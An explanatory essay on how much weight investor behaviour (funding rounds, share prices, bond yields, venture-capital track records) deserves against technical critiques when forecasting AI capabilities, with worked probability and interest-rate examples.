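# How to weigh investor judgement against technical critiques of AI capabilities

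## What do investors and technical critics disagree about?

Investors and technology companies have put trillions of dollars into artificial intelligence, while some AI researchers argue that today's systems lack abilities that this spending seems to depend on. Anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do has to decide how much weight to give each group's views. *Investor judgement* means what people with money at stake believe, as shown by funding rounds, market prices, company spending or their own statements. A *technical critique* is an argument, based on how AI systems work or perform, that they lack some ability or will continue to lack it.

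The two came into conflict in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argued that artificial superintelligence has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and that this is enough to justify precautions. A commenter called fergusq, an AI researcher, replied that the chance of it arriving in any given decade should be put far below 1% before considering current evidence, and that current language models give little reason to raise that estimate.

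David Mathers, a commenter who does forecasting work on AI, argued that it is hard to raise large sums for something that obviously won't work. Yet outsiders keep giving such sums to companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or beats people at almost all mental work). The investors fergusq had met did not understand the technology at all. At sponsored events, they gave money to almost any company with qualified staff, whatever its AI project. One acquaintance of fergusq's had sold a company for millions when it had a good-sounding idea but no product, clients or research.

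Mathers said he had thought economists considered markets mostly efficient. Yarrow Bouchard, a third commenter, replied that efficiency is less about the market being right than about how hard it is for any one person to beat it. Bouchard added that when the market is wrong, "you're probably wrong too". Bouchard, who did not believe AGI was imminent, gave the idea that generative AI is a great investment as an example of something the market might be wrong about.

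Both sides have better arguments than the anecdotes they cite. In the critics' favour, whether a claim about a system's abilities is true depends on the system, and the wealth of the people who disagree is not evidence. The companies also have a motive to exaggerate, because a chief executive who announced that AGI was far off might ruin the firm. And a sceptic who thinks a private startup is overvalued can do little to push its price down, while betting against public shares is risky without knowing when they will fall. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

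Mathers argued that people who assess a technical argument know they sometimes get it wrong, so they should leave some room for the chance that other competent people are right. Investors lose their own money if a company fools them. Microsoft and Google also know about AI, and it takes some confidence to claim to judge better than they can whether a technology has any real chance. Mathers agreed that AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, and argued only that the chance was not too small to matter.

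That makes fergusq's experience weaker evidence than it first looks. It comes from startup funding and from managers at a day job, whereas the largest spenders have their own research laboratories. But Bouchard's reply does not refute fergusq either. Bouchard is warning people who want to beat the market, and saying that language models cannot learn on the job is not an attempt to do that.

### Four claims

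Separating four kinds of claim clears up much of the confusion. A *capability claim* is about what AI systems can do now, and a *timing claim* is about what they will be able to do by a stated date. A *revenue claim* is about what AI will earn, and for whom. A *price claim* is that some AI asset is worth more or less than it costs today.

Mathers thinks AI has improved a great deal in a short time. People often conclude from such progress that AGI will arrive within a decade, but he doesn't expect it to.

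Investors can also be right about when AI will gain a capability but wrong about which company will earn money from it. One of fergusq's examples was Lovable, a Swedish startup that investors had valued at $6.6 billion. By fergusq's account, it sells a layer on top of another company's language model, in a market where every AI laboratory has its own coding tool. Even if AI does most of a programmer's work by 2030, the money could go to other companies, or customers could benefit through low prices.

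Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the offer price valued the company at roughly 18 times annual revenue. A person can accept that revenue figure, expect it to grow, and still think the price was too high.

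Believing that AI will transform the economy does not settle whether AI companies are priced correctly. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, compares the present with the internet in 1996, when some parts of a technology that went on to change everything were wildly overvalued and others undervalued. Some investors already distinguish between parts of the AI industry in this way. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital backed Anthropic early, said the firm had cut its holdings in chip and data-centre companies while asking for more Anthropic shares (WKNO, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*, 2026). Conversely, someone who thinks AGI is a lifetime away may buy AI shares because coding tools sell well.

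### Forms of investor judgement

In a private funding round, a company sells shares to a few buyers at a price they negotiate. Investors who think the price is far too high can only decline to buy, so the enthusiasts set it. The price then changes when the company next seeks money. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports a reduced target of $1.25 trillion as the latest for OpenAI's private valuation.

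Public share prices are set by a much larger group of investors, who buy and sell daily. A gauge of chip shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Traders had changed their minds about earnings, or about what earnings are worth, but no one showed a matching drop in AI's capabilities during those six weeks.

Bond prices reflect a narrower judgement. A lender to a data-centre builder gets only interest and the money back, however well the builder does, so the price of the loan depends mostly on the chance of default. Government bond prices can also reflect views about AI, because expectations about economic growth affect interest rates.

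Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The executives who approve it employ AI researchers, so fergusq's complaint applies least to them. CFi.CN's *全球基金经理遭遇AI投资难题* (2026) relays analysts' consensus estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027, 58% more than in 2026, though companies can change their plans.

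Investors risk less by stating an opinion than by acting on it. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November 2026, 169 managers with a combined $461 billion answered the global questions. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, Mint reported. More than half expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Yet more of these managers still held an above-benchmark share of technology stocks than a below-benchmark one, by a margin of 12 percentage points (down from 37 in October). The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, suggested that they doubted the prices and the scale of spending more than the technology. Some may also hold technology stocks to protect their jobs, which would make their holdings poor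 evidence of what they believe. CFi.CN cites fund managers' accounts of colleagues who lost their mandates for holding too little technology.

In one month, fund managers complained of overspending, analysts forecast a steep rise in spending, chip shares slumped, and buyers paid $83 a share for Anthropic stock that the company had first marketed at $70 to $78. These facts don't contradict one another, but they don't amount to a single market view of AI.

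### Forms of technical critique

The simplest critique is to show a system failing at a task. At work, fergusq kept meeting managers who assigned AI to jobs it couldn't do. A careful demonstration is strong evidence about what the tested system can't do, but it goes out of date with the next model unless the critic can explain why the failure should persist.

Another criticism is that a high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) doesn't mean what people take it to mean. In the thread, fergusq cited a 2025 report in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others found steady gains on most standard tests but lower success rates on more realistic workplace tasks. If the tests have little to do with general intelligence, as fergusq holds, the gains are weak evidence of progress towards it. But this doesn't show that progress has stopped, and Mathers noted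 that slower progress on one thing than another is still progress.

The most ambitious critique is that an architecture, the basic design of a system, *cannot* do something. According to fergusq, current algorithms lack continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring skills in use, and no amount of extra data or computing power will supply it. Because this argument rules out a whole path of improvement, it can support a claim about timing, but only with a second premise, that nobody will discover how to achieve continual learning soon. To support that premise, fergusq argued that the past decade produced one major innovation, the transformer design of 2017, and that the rest was increments and scale. An AI researcher has a real advantage in judging whether today's algorithms can learn continually, but a much smaller one in judging how often a field makes discoveries.

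### The efficient market hypothesis

Bouchard's reply draws on the idea of market efficiency from financial economics. The economist Eugene Fama wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) that a market is efficient if prices always "fully reflect" the available information. When traders learn something that makes a share worth more than its price, they compete to buy it, and their buying raises the price until the share is no longer a bargain.

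The efficient market hypothesis predicts that professional fund managers should do no better than a fund that simply holds a broad spread of shares. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the economist John Cochrane reports that on the whole they don't. He also explains that an efficient market can crash, provided that nobody could have predicted the crash from what people knew beforehand, and he corrects the common mistake of reading the hypothesis as a claim that markets foresee the future.

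Even Fama, the founder of the efficient-market hypothesis, calls its extreme version "surely false" in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), because information and trading cost money. In the more sensible version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned. Fama also accepts that company insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect. An AI laboratory's unpublished results could be missing from its share price in this way, whereas traders have had the chance to weigh a public critique.

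Fama's other caution is what he calls the joint-hypothesis problem. Showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of the right price, and if the two differ, the theory may be what is wrong. For AI shares, that theory has to include a forecast of what AI will earn, which is a large part of the dispute.

In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Walker interviewed Fama and borrowed the economist Richard Thaler's summary of the efficient-market hypothesis as two claims, that the price is right and that there is no free lunch. Bouchard's reply depends only on there being no free lunch. Mathers wants to learn something about AGI from the fact that investors pay, which requires something closer to the price being right, and the evidence for that is weaker.

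The number of people who can take Bouchard's advice is also limited. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) uses a small model to show why. Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that pays θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Those who have paid buy when θ is high, which raises the price, and everyone else tries to infer θ from the price without paying. They can't infer it exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect either a high θ or a low supply.

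Without the random supply, traders can work out θ exactly from the price, so those who paid for the information see that they could have had it for free and stop paying. But once nobody pays, the price contains no information and paying becomes worthwhile again, so there is no stable outcome. With random supply, traders buy information until its advantage just covers its cost, and the price only partly reflects what they know.

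How large a part? Where some traders pay and others don't, the paper's equations give the squared correlation between the price and θ as

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, roughly how much research can find out compared with what it can't. With n = 1 and ac = 0.1, ρ² is about 0.78. Double the cost of information and it falls to about 0.51.

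Prices are informative, then, only if some people can make money by disagreeing with them. Bouchard saw this problem and mentioned the worry that index funds, whose owners defer to the market on everything, might make it less efficient. Finding out whether an AI design can ever do a given thing is expensive, and the answer is unreliable. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, this means that the cost of information, c, is high and its quality, n, is low, so prices should reflect less of what the best-informed people know. They proved their results only for one convenient set of assumptions, so the model suggests the direction of this effect but not its size.

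### Degrees of belief

The 1% chance Chappell writes about is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly someone expects an event given what they know, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Nobody can check it by rerunning the next decade a hundred times and counting how often the event happens.

Bouchard objected that this makes such numbers unfalsifiable, since after ten years without AGI a person who had said 2%, 20% or even 60% could still claim to have been right. How far this objection holds depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. A decade without AGI has a probability of 0.98 on the 2% view and 0.40 on the 60% view, a ratio of about 2.5, so the 60% forecaster should lose some credit. Between 2% and Bouchard's other figure, 0.002%, the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the decade would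 barely help to choose between them. By the same test, if investors would have paid as much for good coding tools with no AGI in prospect, their investment is hardly evidence of AGI.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so nobody can establish it from a single prediction about AGI.

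A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, but it is hard to say which cases are comparable to AGI. AGI has never happened, so everyone in the thread had to reason from something else. Mathers supposed a 25% chance within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% a decade, and divided that by five for the coming decade, which gave 0.5%. He admitted that the 25% might be far too high. As a warning, fergusq cited Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer that excited people in the 1840s, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell thought an average over all decades was far too low a starting point, and would count only decades like the present one, with startling recent progress and a fair number of experts who think superintelligence may be near.

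## What does an investment reveal, and how accurate are investors?

In the forum thread, David Mathers argued that outsiders would be unlikely to keep giving large sums to AGI companies if the project obviously couldn't work. The strength of this argument depends on how confident investors must be before they invest. Venture capitalists, who fund young private companies, can need very little confidence.

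### The break-even probability

Suppose a venture either fails and returns nothing, or succeeds and returns M times the money. If it succeeds with probability p, the average return over many such bets is

p × M + (1 − p) × 0 = pM

Suppose also that the investor needs an average multiple of R to cover costs, risk and years of waiting. The bet is worth making whenever pM is at least R, so the lowest acceptable chance of success, the *break-even probability*, is

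p = R/M

An investor who needs an expected return of 3 times the money, and would get 100 times on success, should invest if the chance of success is at least 3%, even though at 3% the investor expects to lose the whole stake 97 times in 100. If success would pay 300 times, the break-even probability falls to 1%, the figure Chappell used for superintelligence within five years. With that payoff, someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 40% would both invest.

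An investment sets only a lower limit on the investor's belief, and outsiders can't easily work out that limit because they don't know M. An investor may write a large cheque for a fair chance of a good business or a tiny chance of an enormous one. The lower limit is enough to support Mathers's modest conclusion that the chance of AGI is not negligible, provided the payoff depends on AGI, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2% and 20%.

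For the largest AI companies, M can't be anywhere near 100. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a hundred times that would exceed a year of the whole world's output. Imagine a buyer who wanted 1.5 times the money and thought the shares might triple. If the alternative were losing everything, the break-even probability would be 50%. But a company with revenue running at $81 billion a year would probably keep some value even if its larger ambitions failed. When failure returns S times the money, the formula becomes

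p = (R − S)/(M − S)

and if the shares would keep 80% of their value, the buyer needs only about a 32% chance of success. "Success" here means that the shares triple, which is a matter of revenue and price. They could do that without AGI.

One venture firm's results show how few successes a portfolio needs. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, studies a Chicago firm that backs very young companies in the American Midwest. The paper reports the value of 89 of the firm's investments as of December 2022. Only 19 were worth more than 3 times their cost, yet the average across all 89, counting each equally, was about 3 times. One company, acquired for almost 70 times the firm's investment, accounts for roughly a quarter of that average.

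### Fees, rivals and imitation

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money, and a bet can benefit them without benefiting their clients. Under a common arrangement, clients pay the firm an annual fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of any profit. On a $1 billion fund, the annual fee adds up to $200 million over ten years, even if no company succeeds. The firm shares in the gains while the clients bear nearly all the losses, so it can profit from long shots that the clients would turn down.

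A firm with bad results will struggle to raise its next fund, which ought to restrain it, but the results arrive late. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical wait for a stock-market listing, a sale or a very large funding round at 8 to 12 years. By then the firm may have raised two more funds based on paper valuations.

Clients also compare managers with one another, as they did when they withdrew mandates from managers who held too little technology. If a rival owns the winner, a manager who turned it down loses more than the profit. Let L be this extra loss, in multiples of the stake. Declining then carries an expected penalty of pL, so the manager should invest when pM is at least R − pL, and the break-even probability becomes R/(M + L). With R = 3, M = 100 and L = 50, it drops from 3% to 2%. The 50 is invented, but any fear of missing a winner lowers the threshold,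 so the investment reveals less about the odds.

Imitation causes a different problem, because it makes one judgement look like several. Suppose a fund's own research approves a technology 70% of the time if the technology will work and 30% of the time if it won't. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and an observer who started at 10% should move to about 21%. Approvals from three funds that did their research separately would justify about 59%, but if the second and third funds only copied the first, the observer should stay at 21%.

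Few outsiders can tell which of these has happened. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people bringing AI tools into venture firms and count "socially grounded conviction" among the human strengths that AI systems struggle to replicate. It may well be a strength, but when investors reach their convictions together, their judgements are not independent evidence.

### The winner's curse

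A price can be too high even if investors are right on average. Suppose ten investors value a company that is worth $10 billion. None of them is biased, but their estimates form a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of $2 billion. The highest of the ten will average about $13.1 billion. If that investor wins the deal by paying the full estimate, the price will be about $3 billion too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse as more bidders join. With a hundred bidders, the highest estimate averages about $15 billion.

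Experienced bidders know about the winner's curse and offer less than their estimate, so the real overpayment should be smaller than in the example. In a private round, though, sceptics can't push the price down.

Contract terms can also push a private company's headline valuation above what its shares are worth. The newest shares often carry protections that older shares lack, and the headline figure values every share as if it had them. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) uses an earlier estimate that unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, are overvalued by 48% on average. It therefore cuts the latest valuation of each company that is still private by 32%. The same correction would reduce the $6.6 billion valuation of Lovable, fergusq's example, to about $4.5 billion, though an average is weak evidence about any one company.

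### How well do venture investors choose?

The firm that Jang and Kaplan studied considered 8,815 deals between August 2015 and December 2021. It scored 366 of the companies in depth and invested in 114. By March 2024, roughly 10% of all the companies it saw had raised at least $10 million in venture capital, compared with 15% of those it scored and turned down and 32% of those it backed. The firm could evidently tell better companies from worse ones at a very early stage, though about two-thirds of its choices had raised less than $10 million by then.

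Some of that gap may come from the firm's own backing. The firm gave its companies little operational help, but it expected to help them raise their next round. Later venture funding is also an awkward measure of success, because it partly reflects how well the firm anticipated what other venture investors would like. None of the companies had yet gone public. Jang and Kaplan disclose that Kaplan has money in startups and venture funds, though not in this one.

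*VCBench* defines success much more strictly. A company had to be sold or listed at a valuation above $500 million, or raise more than $500 million. The success rate was 1.9% for the market as a whole, 3.2% for Y Combinator, a well-known programme for new startups, and 5.6% for the top venture firms. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Vela Research, built the benchmark to compare language models with investors, and most of the models they tried did better than these human baselines. But the models were sorting a set of founders in which 9% had succeeded, so the researchers had to scale up the investors' figures to make the comparison.

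Moving from 1.9% to 5.6% multiplies the odds of success by about 3, which is the likelihood ratio. Backing from a top firm is therefore real evidence that a company will become very large, but about 94 in 100 companies with that backing don't become that large.

### Predictable mistakes

Diag Davenport, a behavioural scientist, asked whether an algorithm could have spotted bad investments in advance. He studied 16,054 companies that had been through the top 100 startup incubators and accelerators between 2009 and 2016, along with their venture deals over the next five years. According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport trained the algorithm on companies from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016.

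Davenport called an investment "predictably bad" if its predicted return was lower than what the investor could readily have earned elsewhere. By that standard, about half of the investments were predictably bad, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). They cost investors 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points of return, which came to more than $900 million on $9 billion. (Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* gives 100 basis points, which doesn't fit the dollar figures.)

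Institutional Investor also reports that companies the algorithm rated as poor reached a sale, a listing or a late funding round only 5% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show they were bad investments. If each of those exits had paid 100 times the money invested, the break-even formula would have required only a 3% chance of success. Davenport's case therefore depends on his estimates of returns, which a few enormous winners can change a great deal.

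Jang and Kaplan also object to Davenport's data, which came from the commercial database PitchBook. They say PitchBook describes companies as they are now, whereas the investors had to decide using what they could see at the time. If the algorithm had even a little information from after the investments were made, the comparison would make the investors look worse than they were.

French government records largely avoid this problem, because founders answered a detailed survey when their companies were new. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used surveys of 121,936 companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 or 2010. They trained an algorithm on companies from the first three years and tested it on those from 2010.

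The algorithm's predictions matched investors' choices more closely than Davenport's result might suggest. When Lyonnet and Stern ranked companies by their predicted chance of a successful exit, the median venture-backed company was at the 83rd percentile. But investors also backed some companies with poor predicted performance and passed over others with good predicted performance. Dropping the half of their portfolio with the lowest predictions would have raised the average multiple by an estimated 40%, and investing only in the top 1% of companies by predicted performance would have raised it by nearly 200%.

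The second figure is less certain than it looks, because Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate what venture investors would have earned from companies that never took venture money. The records also don't show which founders wanted venture investment. When the researchers considered only companies in the same industries and places as venture-backed ones, the estimated gain fell to 50%. That is still large, and it suggests that missing a good company costs investors more than backing a bad one, which can lose only what they put in.

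In all three studies, investors paid too much attention to founders. In France, graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as the effect of their schooling on success justified, and founders in Paris were twice as likely. Jang and Kaplan found that the Chicago firm's score for a company's team helped predict whether the company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. The scores for product and market predicted both of these later outcomes better. Davenport said in Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) that founders' backgrounds do matter, but that investors "rely on these things too much".

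This fits fergusq's story about investors who would fund almost any AI project with qualified staff. A new AI laboratory often has little to show at first except its founders' reputations, and these studies find investors' judgement weakest in such cases.

An algorithm would not necessarily judge AI better than investors do. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* finds that venture firms that adopt data tools get better at avoiding failures among startups that resemble earlier ones, but become less likely to pick the rare major success. Algorithms learn from what has usually worked, and a technology that changed the whole economy would, almost by definition, have few precedents in the training data.

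### Good ranking, poor calibration

An investor who only has to choose between companies can rely on a good ranking, but a forecaster needs a probability. Being good at ranking companies does not guarantee being good at estimating probabilities.

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, tested both skills on 559 product ideas. Inventors had sent the ideas to a Canadian advice programme between 1989 and 1993 and paid for an assessment. The programme's analysts, who were advisers and not investors, rated each idea on 37 features, such as likely profitability and technical risk. They then used their judgement to give it an overall grade from A to E. The researchers later asked the inventors whether they had ever started selling the product, and 60 said they had.

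The grades ranked the ideas very well. Inventors brought 71% of the A-rated ideas to market, against 24% of the Bs, 20% of the Cs, 4% of the Ds and 1% of the Es. But if an A, B or C counts as a prediction of success, the analysts were right 79% of the time, while someone who predicted failure for every idea would have been right 89% of the time without identifying a single success. Most of the analysts' errors were among the 148 ideas they favoured, 103 of which never reached the market.

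To test calibration, Åstebro and Koehler had to turn the grades into probabilities, so they built a statistical model of how the analysts graded and used its output as the analysts' forecasts. These forecasts were too high overall and too extreme. They attribute this to the analysts examining each idea closely but paying too little attention to the base rate of 11%, the share of all the ideas that reached the market.

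This test is limited because the model estimates how likely the analysts were to recommend an idea, and people can recommend an idea without thinking it will probably succeed. Before seeing any data on outcomes, the senior analyst had said that the programme expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which is close to the actual rate. So the study is good evidence that experts can rank ideas well, but weaker evidence that they believed the wrong probabilities. Anyone who reads a high grade or a large investment as a high chance of success will still be badly misled.

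Venture capitalists did worse in an older experiment that Åstebro and Koehler describe. The 51 participants, all very experienced, predicted the outcomes of early-stage projects, and their average accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 39.5%. A simple model that weighted each factor equally was right 60% of the time.

### Luck, skill and access

The averages in these studies hide large differences between investors. Jackson and Strebulaev used archived websites and commercial databases to trace the careers of about 103,000 people at American venture firms from 1996 to 2025. Of these, 37,290 were investment staff, and 16,425 were credited with at least one deal. The researchers could estimate profits for 12,151, of whom the top 5%, about 600 people, made about 90% of the $1.2 trillion in net profits. The top 1% made 57%.

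Luck alone could produce numbers similar to these, even if no investor were unusually skilled. The investors in the study had about eight deals each. If they were all equally skilled and each deal had a 1% chance of an enormous payoff, about 8% of them would hold all the winning deals.

A better test of skill is whether past success predicts later success. Jackson and Strebulaev count a deal as successful if the company later went public, sold for at least five times the capital it had raised, or reached a $1 billion valuation. About 14% of deals met that standard. Investors with five or more earlier successes were 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed with their next deal than investors with none. That difference is large and would be hard to explain by luck.

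Successful investors may also do well partly because they get to see better companies, not just because they have better judgement. To test this, Jackson and Strebulaev used the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the top 100 venture investors. They compared people who just made the list with people who just missed it, assuming the two groups were about equally able. Those who made it were 4 to 8% more likely to have successful investments in the next few years. The gain came from new deals and not from companies they had already invested in, so the most likely explanation is that fame got them into better deals. *Forbes* doesn't publish its exact method, so the researchers had to estimate who the near misses were.

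Clients may not benefit from the skill either. Funds backed more successful companies when their teams had the backgrounds associated with success, but Jackson and Strebulaev found no sign that these funds earned higher returns after fees. The most successful investors may keep the extra value by charging higher fees, or the available data on fund returns may be too limited to show a difference. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

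### A venture investor's forecasts about AI

Most of this research covers startups of all kinds. The State of AI Report provides one of the few public records of AI forecasts linked to a venture investor. Nathan Benaich, who founded the venture firm Air Street Capital, leads this annual review. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them.

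Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the authors count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The latest batch did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. The authors publish a breakdown by subject that covers 57 of the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions:

| Subject | Score with half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded |
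|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Media | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

There are far too few predictions to conclude that a venture investor's team understands AI research better than it understands investment. If one investment miss had been a hit, the investment score would have risen from 38% to 63%, level with the research score. Even for the 16 research predictions, a 95% confidence interval for the share of outright hits runs from about 33% to 77%.

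The authors also grade their own predictions. They publish a reason for each verdict and say they never edit a prediction afterwards, so readers can check the grades, but the 13 partial verdicts leave plenty of room for generous grading. The overall score is also hard to interpret. The authors deliberately choose unlikely-sounding events, so getting half of them right could be excellent. But without a stated probability for each prediction, or a rival forecaster who answered the same questions, nobody can tell how good the score is or measure calibration.

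The wrong predictions are more informative than the overall score, because many had the right direction but the wrong date. One prediction from 2023 was that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This did happen, but after the deadline. People who follow the field closely for a living can still be wrong about timing by a year or more, even when they are predicting only one year ahead.

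The forecasters call another wrong prediction their worst of recent years. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because the companies had not found a product that customers wanted, but it continued. They think they underestimated how strongly a good story attracts investors. If they were right about the products, investors were also putting in money without evidence that the product worked commercially.

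### Picking companies and judging technology

These studies measure how well investors pick, from many young companies, those that will raise more money or sell for a high price. An investor can be very good at this while knowing little about what the technology will eventually be able to do. Most successful startups use technology that already works. For example, a venture capitalist who backed a food-delivery company early had to judge its customers and competitors, not the limits of an algorithm.

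The likelihood ratio of 3 for a top firm's backing compares companies that become very large with companies that don't. A company can become very large by selling ordinary coding tools, so the ratio doesn't apply to fergusq's claim that current algorithms can't learn continually. If a company would be worthless without a breakthrough, investment in it is stronger evidence about the technology, but investors may still break even on average if the chance of a breakthrough is only a few per cent.

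Some investors deserve more attention than others. In Jackson and Strebulaev's data, 52.3% of venture capitalists with at least six successes had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics as undergraduates, compared with 39.5% of all venture capitalists with deals. Investors who had worked at technology companies also made about $54 million more over their careers than those who hadn't, after adjusting for stock market returns over the same periods.

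These are correlations, and people with such backgrounds may just get better access. Still, they are evidence against treating all investors as equally ignorant of the technology, which fergusq's anecdotes might encourage. A bet on a technical breakthrough by someone with relevant training and a string of earlier successes is stronger evidence than the same bet by a fund that followed others in.

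## What do interest rates, share prices and spending say about transformative AI?

Anyone who lends to the United States government for thirty years has to think about the whole economy, not just one company as a venture investor might. The interest rate on these loans may therefore show whether investors expect *transformative AI*, which is AI that changes economic growth, living standards or human survival on a large scale. Economists have also looked for signs of this expectation in share prices and technology companies' spending on data centres.

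### Why transformative AI might raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

Saving means giving up some spending now to spend more later. If people expect AI to make everyone much richer soon, the argument goes, they would rather spend today, while they are still comparatively poor. They save less and borrow more, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

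If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save, because nobody will be alive to spend the savings, so rates should rise then too. A low real interest rate would therefore be evidence against both utopia and extinction.

There is less evidence about extinction than about growth. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they relied on how individuals respond to their own chances of dying. For example, when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. It is less clear that people who feared human extinction would stop saving, since some might save in case humanity survived.

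The simplest version of the theory is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, which is what people spend on goods and services. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

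If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for successful transformative AI, would give 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the historical data they examined.

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. To allow for uncertainty, consider a bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years and nothing before then. Its price today is

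P = e^(−ρT) × E[u′(C_T)] / u′(C_0)

where C_0 is consumption today and C_T is consumption in T years. The term u′(C), called marginal utility, is the value of a little more consumption to someone who already has C. E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The factor e^(−ρT) discounts the payment for the wait.

A bond's yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets by holding it until it pays out. A high price means a low yield. If marginal utility is C^(−γ), the yield y is

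y = ρ − (1/T) × ln E[(C_T/C_0)^(−γ)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. When there is only one possible future, this gives the same answer as the Ramsey rule.

### How likely would transformative AI have to be?

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows continuously at 2% a year, a 30-year bond yields 3%. Over those 30 years, consumption grows by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8.

Suppose everyone learns that growth will jump to 30% a year from year 10. Consumption would multiply by e^(0.2 + 6), or about 490, over 30 years, and the 30-year yield would be 1% + 6.2/30, or about 21.7%, which is unlike anything economists have seen in a market.

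If there is only a 20% chance of that boom, the average in the formula is

0.8 × e^(−0.6) + 0.2 × e^(−6.2) ≈ 0.439 + 0.0004

and the yield is only about 3.7%. The boom contributes almost nothing to the average, because people who are 490 times richer hardly care about one more unit of consumption. From the buyer's point of view, there is a 20% chance that the bond will be nearly worthless, so its price falls by about 20%. Spread over thirty years, that is a small change in yield. For a chance p of the boom, the yield rises by roughly −ln(1 − p)/30, unless p is close to 1.

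| Chance of 30% growth from year 10 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 3.03% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 3.74% |
| 50% | 5.30% |
| 90% | 10.57% |
| 100% | 21.67% |

A 20% chance of extinction within the thirty years would also give a yield of about 3.74%, because a bond is worth nothing if nobody is alive to be repaid.

A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they put the chance at 1% or 20%. Chappell's argument for precautions required only a 1% chance of superintelligence. If every bond trader believed there was a 1% chance, the yield would rise by just 0.03 percentage points, even if superintelligence always led to 30% growth.

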